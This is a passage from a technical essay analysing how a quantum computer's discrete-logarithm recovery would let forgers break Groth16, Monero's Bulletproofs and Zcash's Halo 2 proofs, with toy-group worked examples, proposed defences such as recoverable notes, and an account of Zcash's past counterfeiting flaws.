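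An attacker who wants to break 50 circuits must compute 50 logarithms by the first route, but only one by the second if all the circuits share a first phase. Projects often share one because it saves them from running half the ceremony. *Snarky Ceremonies* names seven projects besides Zcash that ran this two-phase protocol, including Filecoin and Tornado Cash, and notes that some of them started from a continuing public ceremony called Perpetual Powers of Tau. Two projects that started from it have the same τ only if they took the same version of its output file and added nothing of their own.

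A recovered τ therefore affects every circuit that shares the first phase, as with a universal SRS, so the usual description of Groth16's setup as circuit-specific is misleading about the damage from a quantum attack. In *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug* (2026), Ivezic cites a Zcash proposal for the claim that one logarithm on BLS12-381 is enough to attack both of the currency's older private pools, Sprout and Sapling. If the two pools share a first phase, the second route would explain why one logarithm is enough.

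The repair depends on which secret leaks. If it is a circuit's ratio, the project can run a new second phase for that circuit and replace its verification key. If it is τ, every affected project needs a new first phase and then a new second phase for each of its circuits. As with a repeated KZG ceremony, neither repair stops an attacker who still has a quantum computer.

### Replacing Groth16

A forger who knows τ gains about the same against Groth16 as against PLONK with KZG. The systems differ more in how hard the vulnerable part is to replace. In PLONK, a designer can exchange KZG for another commitment scheme. Chaliasos and colleagues single out Groth16 as the exception among systems of this kind, because its prover uses no polynomial commitment. Groth16 has no separate commitment module to replace, since the points of its proving key combine the secrets α, β, δ and τ, and the verifier's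 equation depends on those combinations.

Ivezic draws on an analysis by the cryptologist Andreas Renz, who sorts proof systems by whether their vulnerable component can be replaced. PLONK with KZG does comparatively well because designers could switch to a hash-based commitment scheme and keep the circuit format and the statement being proved, although they would still need new proving software, a new verifier and a new audit. Designers using Groth16 need a different proof system. Renz calls the case of a Groth16 verifier in a system that is hard to upgrade "total collapse".

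Veil and Foom could have avoided their flaw by running one command before launch. For systems that can't swap out the broken part, Renz estimates that specifying, building, auditing and deploying a replacement would take three to five years. He recommends running the old and new verifiers side by side for a limited period while users switch. Ivezic points out that this works only before the old system is broken. After that, a contract that accepts either kind of proof also accepts forged proofs of the old kind.

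## Monero's Bulletproofs: a hidden relation between public points

Monero, a cryptocurrency that hides the amount of every payment, uses a transparent proof system called Bulletproofs. Its public parameters come from hashing, so there was no setup ceremony and no secret to delete. Babbush and colleagues still list Monero among the targets of on-setup attacks. Fixed numbers relate the system's public points to one another, and although nobody has ever known those numbers, a quantum computer could find them.

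### Amounts inside curve points

The network has to check that a payment creates no money, without seeing any amounts. Each coin therefore carries a Pedersen commitment to its amount v:

C = vH + bG

G and H are generators, the fixed public points from which everyone builds commitments. The blinding factor b is a random number that the coin's owner knows. Adding two commitments adds their amounts and their blinding factors. To split a coin of 5 into coins of 3 and 2, the owner chooses blinding factors that make the new commitments add up to the old one, and anyone can check the sum.

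The commitment hides the amount perfectly. For any point C and any amount v, exactly one b fits, so C alone reveals nothing about v, even to an observer with unlimited computing power. Binding is weaker because it depends on the owner being unable to find a second pair (v′, b′) for the same C. Having both pairs would give (v − v′)H = (b′ − b)G, and one division would then give h, the discrete logarithm for which H = hG.

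Monero's H comes from hashing G to a curve point, so nobody picked a number h first and published H = hG, which would have meant knowing h. But h still exists, because every point in the group is a multiple of G. *Intermundium-DL* (Bellare, Riepel and Shea, 2025) points out that hashing the parameters doesn't stop an attacker from computing their discrete logarithms.

Checking sums is not enough, because the arithmetic wraps around. In the toy group of 101 elements, someone could split a coin of 5 into coins of 15 and 91, because 15 + 91 = 106, which is 5 modulo 101. Every new coin therefore needs a range proof. In Monero, this proof shows that the amount lies between 0 and 2^64 − 1. Amounts in that range are far too small to wrap around in a group of about 2^252 elements. *Bulletproofs* (Bünz, Bootle and colleagues, 2017) mainly aimed to shorten these proofs, which then took up about 5 of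 the 5.4 KB in a typical confidential payment.

### One coin, two amounts

Let h be 9 in the toy group, and let the permitted range be 0 to 31. A forger owns a coin of 5 with blinding factor 20. Its commitment is 5H + 20G = 65G. After recovering h, the forger can open the coin to any other amount v′ by changing the blinding factor to

b′ = b + h(v − v′)

For an amount of 80, this is 20 + 9 × (5 − 80) = −655, which is 52 in the field. The forger then spends the coin as if it had always held 80:

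| | Amount | Blinding factor | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old coin, as created | 5 | 20 | 65G |
| Old coin, as spent | 80 | 52 | 65G |
| First new coin | 30 | 12 | 80G |
| Second new coin | 30 | 20 | 88G |
| Third new coin | 20 | 20 | 99G |
| Sum of the new coins | 80 | 52 | 65G |

The commitments balance. The new coins' amounts are all within range, so the forger makes the range proofs for them with ordinary software. The old coin's range proof was also made honestly, but for an amount of 5.

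A real Monero payment has one more step, because the spender doesn't reveal which coin they are spending. They publish a new commitment to its amount, with a ring signature showing that it matches one of 16 coins on the blockchain. Two commitments match if their difference is a multiple of G with no H term. The spender knows the multiplier and uses it as a signing key. A forger who knows h can write the difference between any two of their own commitments as a known multiple of G, so they can sign for a coin of 5 as if it held 80.

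For this attack, the forger needs a coin whose opening they know, and a single coin of their own is enough to create unlimited money. To use someone else's coin, they would need another quantum computation to find its opening and the owner's private key to spend it. Bünz and colleagues warn of "uncontrolled but undetectable inflation", since the amounts stay hidden and every proof passes.

Every range proof in this attack is technically true, because a Pedersen commitment has an opening to every amount, including those within the range. The proof shows that the prover knows an opening within the range, which is useful only while nobody can know more than one opening. In the range proof of Bünz and colleagues, the verifier uses the coin's commitment in just one equation. A forger can therefore also create a coin with an amount outside the range, compute a second opening to an amount within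 the range, and give that opening to the ordinary prover.

### How the range proof stays short

In binary, an amount of 5 is the list 1, 0, 1, 0, with the lowest bit first. The prover combines the list into a single point, called a vector commitment, by multiplying each entry by its own hashed generator and adding the results. It must then show that every entry is 0 or 1 and that the entries, weighted by 1, 2, 4 and 8, add up to the amount.

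For an n-bit amount, this comes to 2n + 1 conditions. Random challenges combine them into one claim about an inner product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries in two lists. The prover could prove this claim by sending both lists, with random numbers mixed in to hide the bits, but the proof would be long. The inner-product argument shortens it by repeatedly halving the lists.

Take the claim that the secret list 1, 0, 1, 0 and the public list 1, 2, 4, 8 have the inner product 5. In Bulletproofs, the second list is inside the commitment too and shrinks in the same way, but leaving it public keeps the example small. With generators G₁ to G₄ for the entries and another, U, for the inner product, the commitment is

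P = G₁ + G₃ + 5U

Each round has three steps:

1. The prover cuts both lists in half and computes two cross terms. The right half of the secret list times the left half of the public list gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 1. The left half of the secret list times the right half of the public list gives 1 × 4 + 0 × 8 = 4. The prover sends a point for each, here G₁ + U and G₃ + 4U.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge x. In practice, it comes from a hash.
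3. The secret list becomes its left half plus x times its right half. The public list and the generators become their left half plus 1/x times their right half.

The new inner product is the old one plus x times the first cross term plus 1/x times the second. With x = 2, it is 5 + 2 × 1 + 4/2 = 9. The verifier updates P by adding twice the first point and half the second, without seeing the secret list.

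| | Secret list | Public list | Inner product | Cross terms | Next challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 5 | 1 and 4 | 2 |
| After round 1 | 3, 0 | 3, 6 | 9 | 0 and 18 | 3 |
| After round 2 | 3 | 5 | 15 | | |

Finally, the prover sends the 3. The verifier computes the 5 from the public list and checks that the updated commitment equals 3 times the last generator plus 15U.

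A list of 64 entries takes six rounds and 12 points, and doubling its length adds only one more round. A complete range proof for 64 bits consists of 16 points and 5 numbers, or 672 bytes at 32 bytes each. The verifier's work grows faster than the proof, in proportion to the length of the list, because the last generator combines all the original ones. In the example, it is G₁ + G₂/3 + G₃/2 + G₄/6.

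### Where the soundness proof needs the assumption

To prove the security theorem for the inner-product argument, Bünz and colleagues describe a procedure that takes a prover who often convinces the verifier, rewinds it to just after it sent its two cross-term points, and gives it a different challenge. Three answers for the same pair of points provide enough linear equations to solve for the longer lists, and a fourth confirms their inner product. Repeating this for every round recovers the original lists.

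The procedure may instead find a relation between the generators, meaning a set of multipliers, not all zero, with which they add up to 0G. For the toy G and H, one such relation is H + 92G = 0G, because 9 + 92 = 101. By the theorem, the procedure finds either lists that satisfy the claim or such a relation, whether or not discrete logarithms are hard. The designers rule out the second case by assuming that discrete logarithms are hard. Against a quantum computer, the theorem still holds, but an accepted proof no longer guarantees that the prover has lists that satisfy the claim.

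### From ranges to any computation

Bünz and colleagues extend Bulletproofs to any circuit of additions and multiplications. The proof has about 2·log₂(n) + 13 elements for n multiplications, so the proof for a trillion multiplications would be only about 3 KB. But the verifier would have to combine about two trillion points, so the system is poorly suited to training runs.

Any coin can be opened to some amount within the range, but a false claim about training may have no private values that satisfy the circuit. In that case, a forger using the ordinary prover would fail.

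The number h alone is still enough to forge a proof. The forger fills the circuit with arbitrary values, even zeros, and follows the protocol until the verifier compares a combined result with Pedersen commitments that the prover sent earlier. Suppose those commitments add up to 40H + 12G, which is 69G, while the forger's values give 50 instead of 40. The verifier would catch this mismatch if the forger didn't know h. Knowing h, the forger can claim that the sum commits to 50 with blinding factor 12 + 9 × (40 − 50) = 23, because 50H + 23G is also 69G. The forger can then carry out the inner-product argument honestly, since the forger's two lists really do have the inner product 50.

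This is universal forgery for every circuit that uses the same G and H. An outsider needs at least one more quantum computation to forge a proof about somebody else's Pedersen commitment, because they must know which multiple of G the commitment is.

Swapping the contents of a vector commitment also takes more than knowing h. Suppose a developer commits to a million weights in one point, with a separate generator for each weight, and later wants to claim it committed to a different model. It multiplies each generator by the old weight minus the new one and adds the results to get a single point D = dG. Adding d to the blinding factor then makes the new weights fit the old commitment. The developer needs one quantum run to find d for each substitute model. To choose substitutes freely on an ordinary computer, it would need to know a million logarithms, one for each generator, whereas with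 KZG it would need only τ.

A commitment shorter than the data can't be perfectly binding, because it must have more than one possible opening. Its security always depends on nobody being able to find a second one.

### Which schemes survive a few logarithms

Bellare and colleagues worked out how much security several schemes keep once an attacker has the logarithms of their shared public parameters.

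| Scheme | Purpose | Security once the attacker has the logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Okamoto, Katz–Wang | signatures | fully secure if ordinary Schnorr signatures are |
| Cramer–Shoup | encryption | secure if the attacker can get messages decrypted only before seeing the target, otherwise unknown |
| SPAKE2 | agreeing on a key from a shared password | secure for people with strong passwords |
| KOY and its successors | agreeing on a key from a shared password | broken for everyone |
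| Three recent blind signature schemes | signing a message without seeing it | forgeable |

Okamoto signatures remain secure when h is known, even though an Okamoto public key has the same form as a Pedersen commitment, s₁G + s₂H. Anyone who knows h can write the key as (s₁ + hs₂)G, which is an ordinary Schnorr key. To forge a signature, an attacker still has to find s₁ + hs₂, which takes a separate discrete logarithm for each user. The key's owner can use h to find other pairs (s₁, s₂) that fit the key, but gains nothing, because the original pair already let them sign anything.

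The owner of a commitment is the person who might cheat, and a second pair that opens it lets them claim a different amount. Pedersen commitments are therefore broken wherever people use them to hold an owner to a hidden value.

### Fresh generators

One possible defence is to replace the generators often. This is much easier than replacing an SRS, because anyone can hash a new seed into new points without a ceremony. Designers can replace G as well as H, so that an attacker wouldn't get a head start from knowing one of the points in advance. Bellare and colleagues consider giving every user separate parameters and note that this makes public keys larger.

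If each deployment had its own generators, an attacker would need a new quantum run for each one. A recovered h would be useless in other deployments, so the attacker would have less to sell to people without a quantum computer. But within a deployment, one run would still let the attacker forge unlimited proofs.

Monero can't give every coin its own H, because amounts add up only if the commitments share their generators. It could move the network to a new H, but people would have to convert their old coins by proving that the old and new commitments hold the same amount. Anyone who knew the old h could turn a coin of 5 into a coin of 80 during the conversion, so the move would have to finish before anyone could compute the old h. The new h would be just as easy to compute.

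Proofs of training are more independent of one another, so each could have its own generators. The seed would have to include fresh public randomness, or a forger could choose a seed and compute the logarithm before starting the proof. Like a fresh SRS for every proof, this defence would still fail once an attacker can finish a quantum run before the proof is due. Verification would also be slower, because checking many Bulletproofs together saves time only if they share generators.

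### Monero's plans

Monero now uses Bulletproofs+, a shorter variant that also depends on discrete logarithms. Forkast's *Privacy protocol Monero completes upgrade to make transactions more private* reports that it arrived in the 2022 upgrade that also set the ring size to 16. The next planned upgrade, FCMP++, replaces ring signatures with proofs that hide each spent coin among more than 100 million others. Its developers first aimed for mid-2026. EconoTimes' *Monero's FCMP++ Privacy Plan Would Replace Ring Signatures* described it on 20 October 2026 as still a plan, with no activation date in the developers' audit proposal.

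FCMP++ won't stop a quantum forger. According to Monero.how's *Monero Weekly Roundup* (2026), Google's estimate made the quantum threat a major topic at the Monero Research Lab in April. The developer tevador set out a three-step roadmap: FCMP++, then a new address system called Jamtis-PQ that protects privacy but not soundness, and finally a complete quantum-safe protocol. Babbush and colleagues report that Luke Parker, another prominent Monero developer, has called for a moratorium on work on quantum-vulnerable protocols.

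Protecting privacy first makes sense because a later upgrade can't hide data already on the blockchain. The final step will also require a lot of storage. Monero.how estimates 100 to 500 KB per quantum-safe transaction. At April's rate of about 21,800 transactions a day, the blockchain would grow by 2 to 11 GB daily.

Replacing the proof system doesn't fix the commitments in existing coins. Bünz and colleagues warn that someone can create a coin today and later use a quantum computer to open it to a larger amount. They propose that the owner also publish bH, which together with C forms an ElGamal commitment. For the toy coin of 5, bH is 79G, but the false opening to 80 would need bH to be 64G. Since bH determines b, and C then determines v, even a quantum computer can't find a second opening.

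The owner gives up privacy in return, because a quantum computer can recover b from bH and then work out the amount. Litecoin, a cryptocurrency derived from Bitcoin, included the option to make this switch when it added private transactions in 2022. Babbush and colleagues explain that after the switch, a quantum attacker could read the amounts in these transactions but couldn't create or steal coins.

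## Zcash's Halo 2 pools: forging without a ceremony secret

Zcash holds private payments in shielded pools, each with its own rules and proofs. The Sapling pool uses Groth16, which needed a ceremony. Orchard, which followed in 2022, and its successor Ironwood, which Zcash opened in July 2026, use a version of Halo 2 that needs none. Ivezic reports in *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug* that, according to Zcash's own engineers, one discrete logarithm is enough to attack both Halo 2 pools. Babbush and colleagues write that Orchard eliminated on-setup attacks, but the algebra supports the engineers' claim. A forger who knows how two of Halo 2's public points are related can prove false statements on an ordinary computer for as long as Zcash keeps those points.

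The attack that applies to a Halo 2 system depends on its commitment scheme. ZkAudit uses the halo2 library with KZG, and *ZK-APEX* (2025), a system for proving that an AI model has unlearned particular data, also describes Halo2 with a KZG-type commitment. Provers that use KZG depend on a ceremony's τ. Zcash uses the library's other option, the inner-product argument.

### A generator for each coefficient

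To commit to a polynomial, the prover multiplies each coefficient by its own generator and adds the results. The coefficients of p(X) = 3 + X² are 3, 0 and 1, so the commitment is

C = 3G₀ + 0G₁ + 1G₂

The real scheme also adds a random multiple of one more generator to hide the coefficients, which doesn't affect the attack. The library gets the generators by hashing a fixed label and a counter, so circuits on the same curve share them. The numbers that relate these points exist even though nobody chose them, as with Monero's H.

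The value of p at a point z is the inner product of p's coefficients with the powers of z. At z = 2 the powers are 1, 2 and 4, so p(2) = 3 × 1 + 0 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 7. The argument that Monero uses for its range proofs can therefore prove evaluations too, with the coefficients as the secret list and the powers of z as the public one. It takes 11 halving rounds for 2,048 coefficients. The verifier needs no pairing, so Zcash could choose two curves that don't support pairings, Pallas and Vesta, together called the Pasta curves.

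### Changing the value but not the commitment

Suppose a quantum computer has found that G₁ = 5G₀. Then 5G₀ − G₁ = 0, so a forger can add 5t to the polynomial's constant coefficient and subtract t from its coefficient of X without changing the commitment C. This changes the polynomial's value at z by t(5 − z).

The forger must add 43 to turn the 7 into 50 at z = 2. Since 5 − 2 = 3 and 1/3 is 34 in the field, t = 43 × 34 = 48. The constant becomes 3 + 5 × 48 = 41, and the coefficient of X becomes −48, or 53.

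| | Polynomial | Commitment | Value at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3 + X² | 3G₀ + G₂ | 7 |
| Forged | 41 + 53X + X² | 41G₀ + 53G₁ + G₂ = 3G₀ + G₂ | 50 |

The two commitments are equal because 41 + 53 × 5 = 306, which is 3 modulo 101.

The same trick works with any two generators. If G_j = xG_k, the forger adds t(x·e_k − e_j) to the list of coefficients, where e_k is a list with a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere. The commitment stays the same and the value at z moves by

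t(x·z^k − z^j)

The forger can reach any value this way unless x·z^k = z^j. In the toy example, the exception is z = 5. On a real curve, a random z practically never satisfies this equation.

### What τ would give in addition

KZG's points G, τG, τ²G and so on are also a list of generators, and a forger who knows τ knows every relation between them. A forger who knows one logarithm between two Halo 2 generators has less freedom, because it gives only one relation.

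A KZG forger can open someone else's commitment from the point C alone. In the inner-product argument, the forger must know at least one opening, because the prover works with a list of coefficients. A forger who didn't make the commitment can find an opening with another quantum computation. Suppose G₂ = 11G₀, so that C is 14G₀. A forger who computes the 14 can treat C as a commitment to the constant polynomial 14, then use the first relation with t = 12 to replace it with 74 − 12X, which has the same commitment and equals 50 at X = 2. The forger doesn't learn that the original polynomial was 3 + X², and must compute another logarithm to attack the next commitment.

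Outsiders will rarely need the extra logarithm. The prover makes all the commitments to hidden polynomials in a Halo 2 proof, and the polynomials that describe the circuit are public, so a forger who starts a proof from scratch knows an opening of every commitment in it. The extra logarithm matters when a verifier requires a curve point that someone else published earlier, such as a developer's commitment to its model weights.

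A single relation also limits the forger to one condition. Suppose the verifier asks for the value at 3 as well, where the honest polynomial gives 12 and the forged one gives 7. No choice of t produces both 50 at 2 and 12 at 3. If the forger also knows that G₂ = 11G₀, they can adjust a second number, and 17 + 36X + 66X² meets both conditions with the same commitment. In general, meeting m separate conditions on one committed list takes m independent relations, and so m logarithms.

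The forger also has to run the halving protocol, whereas a KZG forger only computes one point. The ordinary software can do this because the list (41, 53, 1) really does have the inner product 50 with the powers of 2. With a zero added to make four entries, the first two cross terms are 1 and 83. A challenge of 2 then shrinks the two lists to (43, 53) and (3, 6). Their inner product is 43 in the field, which matches the verifier's result from 50 + 2 × 1 + 83/2. The work grows with the length of the polynomial, as it does for an honest prover, but the forger skips the computation that the proof is supposed to be about.

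### Why one relation forges a whole proof

A Halo 2 proof contains claimed values for many polynomials, some of them at more than one point. Halo 2 combines all these claims into a single opening to keep the proof short, so a forger needs only one logarithm.

The earlier KZG forger produced a proof that training ended at a weight of 50. A Halo 2 forger attempting the same proof can commit to the constant polynomials 11, 20, 6 and 8 for L, R, O and H, wait for the challenge 17, and claim the same four values as the KZG forger. The verifier then picks another random number, say 2, and combines the claims using its powers as coefficients.

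| | L | R | O | H | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | |
| Committed constant | 11 | 20 | 6 | 8 | 139 = 38 |
| Claimed value at 17 | 30 | 4 | 9 | 26 | 282 = 80 |

All four values are false, but the forger now has to open only one commitment, 38G₀, to the value 80 at 17. With t = 47, the forger uses the relation G₁ = 5G₀ to replace the constant 38 with the polynomial 71 + 54X. The commitment is still 38G₀, because 71 + 54 × 5 = 341 = 38, and the polynomial's value at 17 is 989 = 80. The verifier accepts the claim that training ended at a weight of 50.

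If the prover opens the polynomials at different points, it first commits to one more polynomial, and a new random challenge then reduces all the claims to one claim at one point. The forger also knows an opening of the extra polynomial, so there is still only one gap to close. The forger uses the relation at the end, after seeing every challenge that determines the size of the gap. Stronger challenges therefore don't prevent the forgery, just as they don't stop a forger who knows τ.

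A single logarithm thus allows universal forgery for every circuit that uses the same generators. Other aims cost more:

| Aim against a transparent system | Logarithms |
|---|---|
| Spend one's own Monero coins at false amounts | one for all coins |
| Prove false statements in Halo 2 | one for all circuits with the same generators |
| Open a commitment that somebody else made | one more per commitment |
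| Make one committed list meet m separate conditions | m |
| Replace all n entries of a committed list at will | n |

### Google's claim and the engineers' count

Babbush and colleagues count Monero's Bulletproofs and the Pedersen commitments in Litecoin's private transactions as targets of on-setup attacks, although nobody generated a secret for either. Orchard also has fixed generators and uses the opening method from Bulletproofs, so by their definition it is open to an on-setup attack.

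Their statement that Orchard eliminated "these on-setup attacks" comes right after a description of the Sapling ceremony and its toxic waste. It is correct in the narrow sense that Orchard has no τ to recover. They don't consider Orchard safe, and warn that quantum computers will break the soundness of Zcash's proofs and could lead to theft and counterfeit money. But Orchard's attackers need a quantum computer only once, and the statement mistakenly suggests that they need it for every forgery. The attackers could also sell the number it computes, as they could sell τ.

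The engineers' count comes from ZIP 2005, a formal proposal to change Zcash. According to Ivezic, the proposal says that attacking Orchard and Ironwood requires computing one logarithm on Pallas or Vesta. Either curve is a possible target because the pools rely on both. The coordinates of points on Pallas belong to the same field as the multipliers on Vesta, so a proof whose commitments are on Vesta can do arithmetic on Pallas points efficiently. Orchard therefore keeps its proofs on Vesta and its payment data on Pallas. In the text of the proposal, *Orchard Quantum Recoverability*, Hopwood and Grigg (2025) explain that the proofs lose soundness and the commitments to payment data lose binding once someone can compute logarithms on these curves.

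An attacker who knows the logarithm between two Vesta generators can forge the proof itself and spend money that never existed. Each Orchard payment also contains Pedersen commitments to amounts, of the same form as Monero's, and a signature showing that the totals balance. An attacker who knows the logarithm between the two fixed Pallas points used in these commitments can produce that signature for totals that don't balance, even if every proof in the payment was honestly generated. Either logarithm is enough to create money, so an upgrade that protected only one of the two curves would not prevent counterfeiting.

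### Notes that a new proof system would not protect

Hopwood and Grigg show that forgers could counterfeit money even if Zcash replaced Halo 2 with a proof system that no quantum computer could break, because the way Zcash records its coins is also vulnerable to quantum computers.

A Zcash coin, called a note, contains an amount, the recipient's address and some random values. The network receives only a commitment to these contents and adds it to a public tree of hashes. To spend a note, the owner proves in zero knowledge that they know an opening of some commitment in the tree.

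The tree's hash function is secure only if logarithms on Pallas are hard to compute. Engineers can fix this fairly easily, because all the commitments at the bottom of the tree are public and anyone can rebuild the tree from them with an ordinary hash function. Hopwood and Grigg also assume that this has been done. The commitments are still not binding, so a forger can create a note worth 5 and later open it as a note worth 80. The new proof system would correctly accept this, because the forger does know how to open a commitment in the tree to a value of 80.

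This attack also takes only one logarithm. To compute a commitment, Zcash cuts the note's contents into short pieces. Each possible piece has its own fixed point on Pallas. Zcash adds up these points, weighted by position, and then adds a random multiple of a separate blinding point. A forger who finds the logarithm of the difference between two of the fixed points, relative to the blinding point, can swap one piece for the other in any of their own notes, including a piece that encodes part of the amount, and adjust the blinding factor to keep the commitment the same.

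Sprout, Zcash's oldest pool, has the opposite weakness. A quantum computer could forge its proofs, which is enough to create money, even though its note commitments use the hash function SHA-256 and would remain secure. A repair has to secure both the proofs and the commitments.

### How recoverable notes work

Hopwood and Grigg keep the commitment formula but change how wallets derive the blinding factor. Wallets used to hash a random seed with one other value from the note. In the new format, they hash the seed with the note's entire contents, including the amount and the address.

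In the Monero example, a forger who knew h could open a coin worth 5 as if it were worth 80, using the blinding factor 52. Under the new rule, the forger would also need a seed that gives 52 when hashed with the amount 80. Knowing h doesn't help find this seed, so the forger has to try seeds one at a time. In the toy field, about one seed in 101 works. On Pallas, with up to 2^32 notes in the tree to target, each guess has about a 1 in 2^221 chance of working.

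The current Orchard and Ironwood circuits don't yet check the rule. They accept any blinding factor, so a forger with the right logarithm could ignore the new format today. The protection begins when Zcash switches off the old protocols and lets people move their money out through a recovery protocol, whose proofs would check how the blinding factor was derived. Zcash's *Quantum Recoverability* lists several open decisions, including the future proof system, the future commitment tree and the full recovery protocol.

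A forger who has the logarithm before the switch can create false money in correctly formatted notes that the recovery protocol would later accept. Hopwood and Grigg call it essential to switch off the old protocols well before a capable quantum computer could exist. After the switch-off, any money still in Sprout, Sapling or old-format Orchard notes would be permanently unspendable. Owners can avoid this by paying the money to themselves in a new-format note. They can usually keep their addresses, because existing wallets derive the necessary keys from a secret seed by hashing.

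The security argument for the new format needed some repair. Each note has a nullifier, like the deposits in Veil, and if an attacker could make two notes with the same nullifier, spending one would block the other. In January, Hornby (2026) pointed out in *ZIP 2005 Spendability Proof Attempt* that the proposal's argument that the format prevents this falsely assumed that the elliptic-curve part of the commitment behaves like a random function. He sketched a replacement argument for the simplest case and warned that it probably contained serious errors.

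Hopwood and Grigg's later text makes a weaker assumption, that the hash behaves randomly while the curve part can be any fixed function that doesn't itself call the hash. For an attacker who makes far fewer than 2^60 hash computations, they bound the chance of success at about 1 in 2^74, even in the worst quantum case. For attacks that anyone could practically carry out, they estimate a chance closer to 1 in 2^134. This is reassuring for the design on paper, but the recovery protocol that must enforce it exists only in outline.

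Shared wallets get weaker protection. In a scheme called FROST, several people each hold part of a signing key, and a minimum number of them must cooperate to spend. The recovery protocol needs an additional key, which every participant holds in full. A thief with a quantum computer might need only one of those copies. Hopwood and Grigg advise such groups to move their money to a fully quantum-safe pool as soon as one supports shared signing.

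### Moving accumulation off elliptic curves

Zcash's engineers would also have to replace Halo 2. The hardest part to replace is accumulation, which lets a verifier postpone the slow part of checking a proof and merge it with the slow parts of other proofs.

In the inner-product argument, the slow part is computing the last generator, which was G₁ + G₂/3 + G₃/2 + G₄/6 in the Monero example. The four multipliers are the coefficients of a polynomial:

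(1 + X/3)(1 + X²/2) = 1 + X/3 + X²/2 + X³/6

The last generator is therefore a commitment to a polynomial that anyone can evaluate quickly from its factors. A polynomial with 2,048 coefficients would have only 11 factors. So the prover can supply the last generator, and the verifier can check it later.

To merge several postponed checks, the verifier adds the supplied points with random weights and asks the prover to open the total at a random point. The verifier can compute the correct value itself by evaluating each polynomial from its factors. This opening is another inner-product argument and ends in one more postponed check, so the verifier does the slow computation only once, however many proofs it merges. A later proof can contain the merging step, so one proof can cover a long chain of earlier ones. But someone who knows a relation between the generators can forge the opening in a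 merging step and get a false proof accepted as part of the chain.

Merging works because commitments can be added, with any weights and any number of times, to give a commitment to the matching sum of the polynomials. Hashes can't be added this way. The leading alternative is lattice commitments, whose security depends on problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions that no known quantum algorithm solves efficiently. Lattice commitments can be added, but they are binding only while the committed numbers stay small, and random weights soon make the numbers large. The prover has to keep splitting them into smaller numbers and proving that the results are within range. Ivezic mentions three recent designs, LatticeFold+, Neo and SuperNeo, which reduce this work or adapt the method to smaller fields. None has had production use comparable to Halo 2's. He concludes that no known quantum-safe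 scheme offers the same kind of addition with similar efficiency.

The classical security proof also doesn't automatically carry over to quantum provers, because it relies on rewinding the prover. A quantum prover's state may change when the verifier reads the first answer, and nobody can copy an unknown quantum state in advance to restore it.

For applications that check each proof separately, engineers could in principle add a hash-based commitment scheme to halo2, which already lets developers choose between two schemes. This would require a new verifier and make proofs larger. Renz, whose analysis Ivezic follows, treats Halo 2's opening method as too closely tied to the verifier to replace, which seems too pessimistic for these applications. For chains of proofs, engineers could do what hash-based systems do and run the whole verifier inside the next proof. Those verifiers are fast enough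 that there is no slow check to postpone. Applications built around Halo 2's accumulation would need a redesign to do this.

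## Zcash's counterfeiting flaws: what can be known after forgery was possible

Zcash's engineers have twice discovered flaws that had left the network open to false proofs for years. Neither flaw required a quantum computer to exploit. Both times, the engineers fixed the flaw but couldn't determine from the proofs on the blockchain whether anybody had already used it to create money. Users of any proof system would face the same problem if somebody recovered its setup secret.

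### Surplus points in the first parameters

Zcash's first shielded pool, Sprout, opened in 2016 using the proof system BCTV14, a variant of an earlier design, Pinocchio. On 1 March 2018 Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind Zcash, noticed while preparing a conference talk that BCTV14's public parameters included points that Pinocchio left out. *On the security of the BCTV Pinocchio zk-SNARK variant* (Gabizon, 2019) showed that these points let anyone turn a valid proof for one public input into an accepted proof for any other.

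Vac's *The infinite inflation glitch* explains the algebra. A BCTV14 proof has eight points, one of which, A, encodes private values. The verifier computes another point from the public inputs and adds it to A, and two of its five checks use only this sum. A cheat could therefore change the public input and adjust A to keep the sum the same. To prevent this, the verifier also checks that the proof contains a point A′ equal to αA, where α is a secret number from the setup. The prover can build A′ only from published points that already contain α. BCTV14 should have published these points only for the private values, but it also published them for the public inputs.

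In the toy group of 101 elements, let α be 9 and let the public input multiply the point 6G. The surplus point is then 54G. To turn an honest proof for the input 5 into one for 80, a forger adds (5 − 80) × 6G to A and (5 − 80) × 54G to A′.

| | Public input | A | A′ | Sum used by the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest proof | 5 | 20G | 79G | 30G + 20G = 50G |
| Forged proof | 80 | 75G | 69G | 480G + 75G = 50G |

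A′ is 9 times A in both rows and the sum hasn't changed, so all five checks pass, even though the forger never learns that α is 9.

Neither provers nor verifiers needed the surplus points, and programs that omitted them were safe. But Sophos' *Zcash fixed a flaw that permitted unlimited counterfeiting* (2019) explains that Zcash had published the points in the transcript of its 2016 ceremony. Destroying the participants' computers didn't remove the risk, because the points were part of the ceremony's intended output. Andrew Miller, a board member of the Zcash Foundation, said the risk would have been much higher if the project had distributed the transcript more effectively.

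Four people knew about the flaw at first. They took the transcript offline and falsely claimed it had been deleted by accident. *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed ‘Infinite Counterfeit’ Cryptocurrency* (Hackett, 2019) reports that they quietly included the fix in Sapling, an upgrade already planned for 28 October 2018. The upgrade replaced BCTV14 with Groth16 and used parameters from a new ceremony. The company's director of security learned of the flaw only afterwards. The team then rebuilt the transcript from the participants' DVDs and posted it again.

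On 13 November the company alerted the teams behind two other affected currencies, Komodo and Horizen, and on 5 February 2019 it told the public. At least one smaller currency, Bitcoin Private, apparently still had the flaw that day.

### A missing constraint in Orchard

In April 2026 Shielded Labs, a non-profit that funds Zcash development, hired Taylor Hornby to look for flaws in the protocol. On 29 May, a day after Anthropic released its AI model Opus 4.8, he used the model to review the Orchard circuit and found a flaw. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) reports that Hornby and the model wrote a complete exploit, which produced unlimited counterfeit money on a private test network.

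The flaw was in an elliptic-curve multiplication. An Orchard note contains two points, a base and that base multiplied by one of the owner's keys. To spend the note, the owner proves that multiplying the first point by their key gives the second. According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026), the circuit used a faster method for the middle part of this multiplication and copied the base into that part. The constraints required the copies to equal one another, but none required them to equal the note's base.

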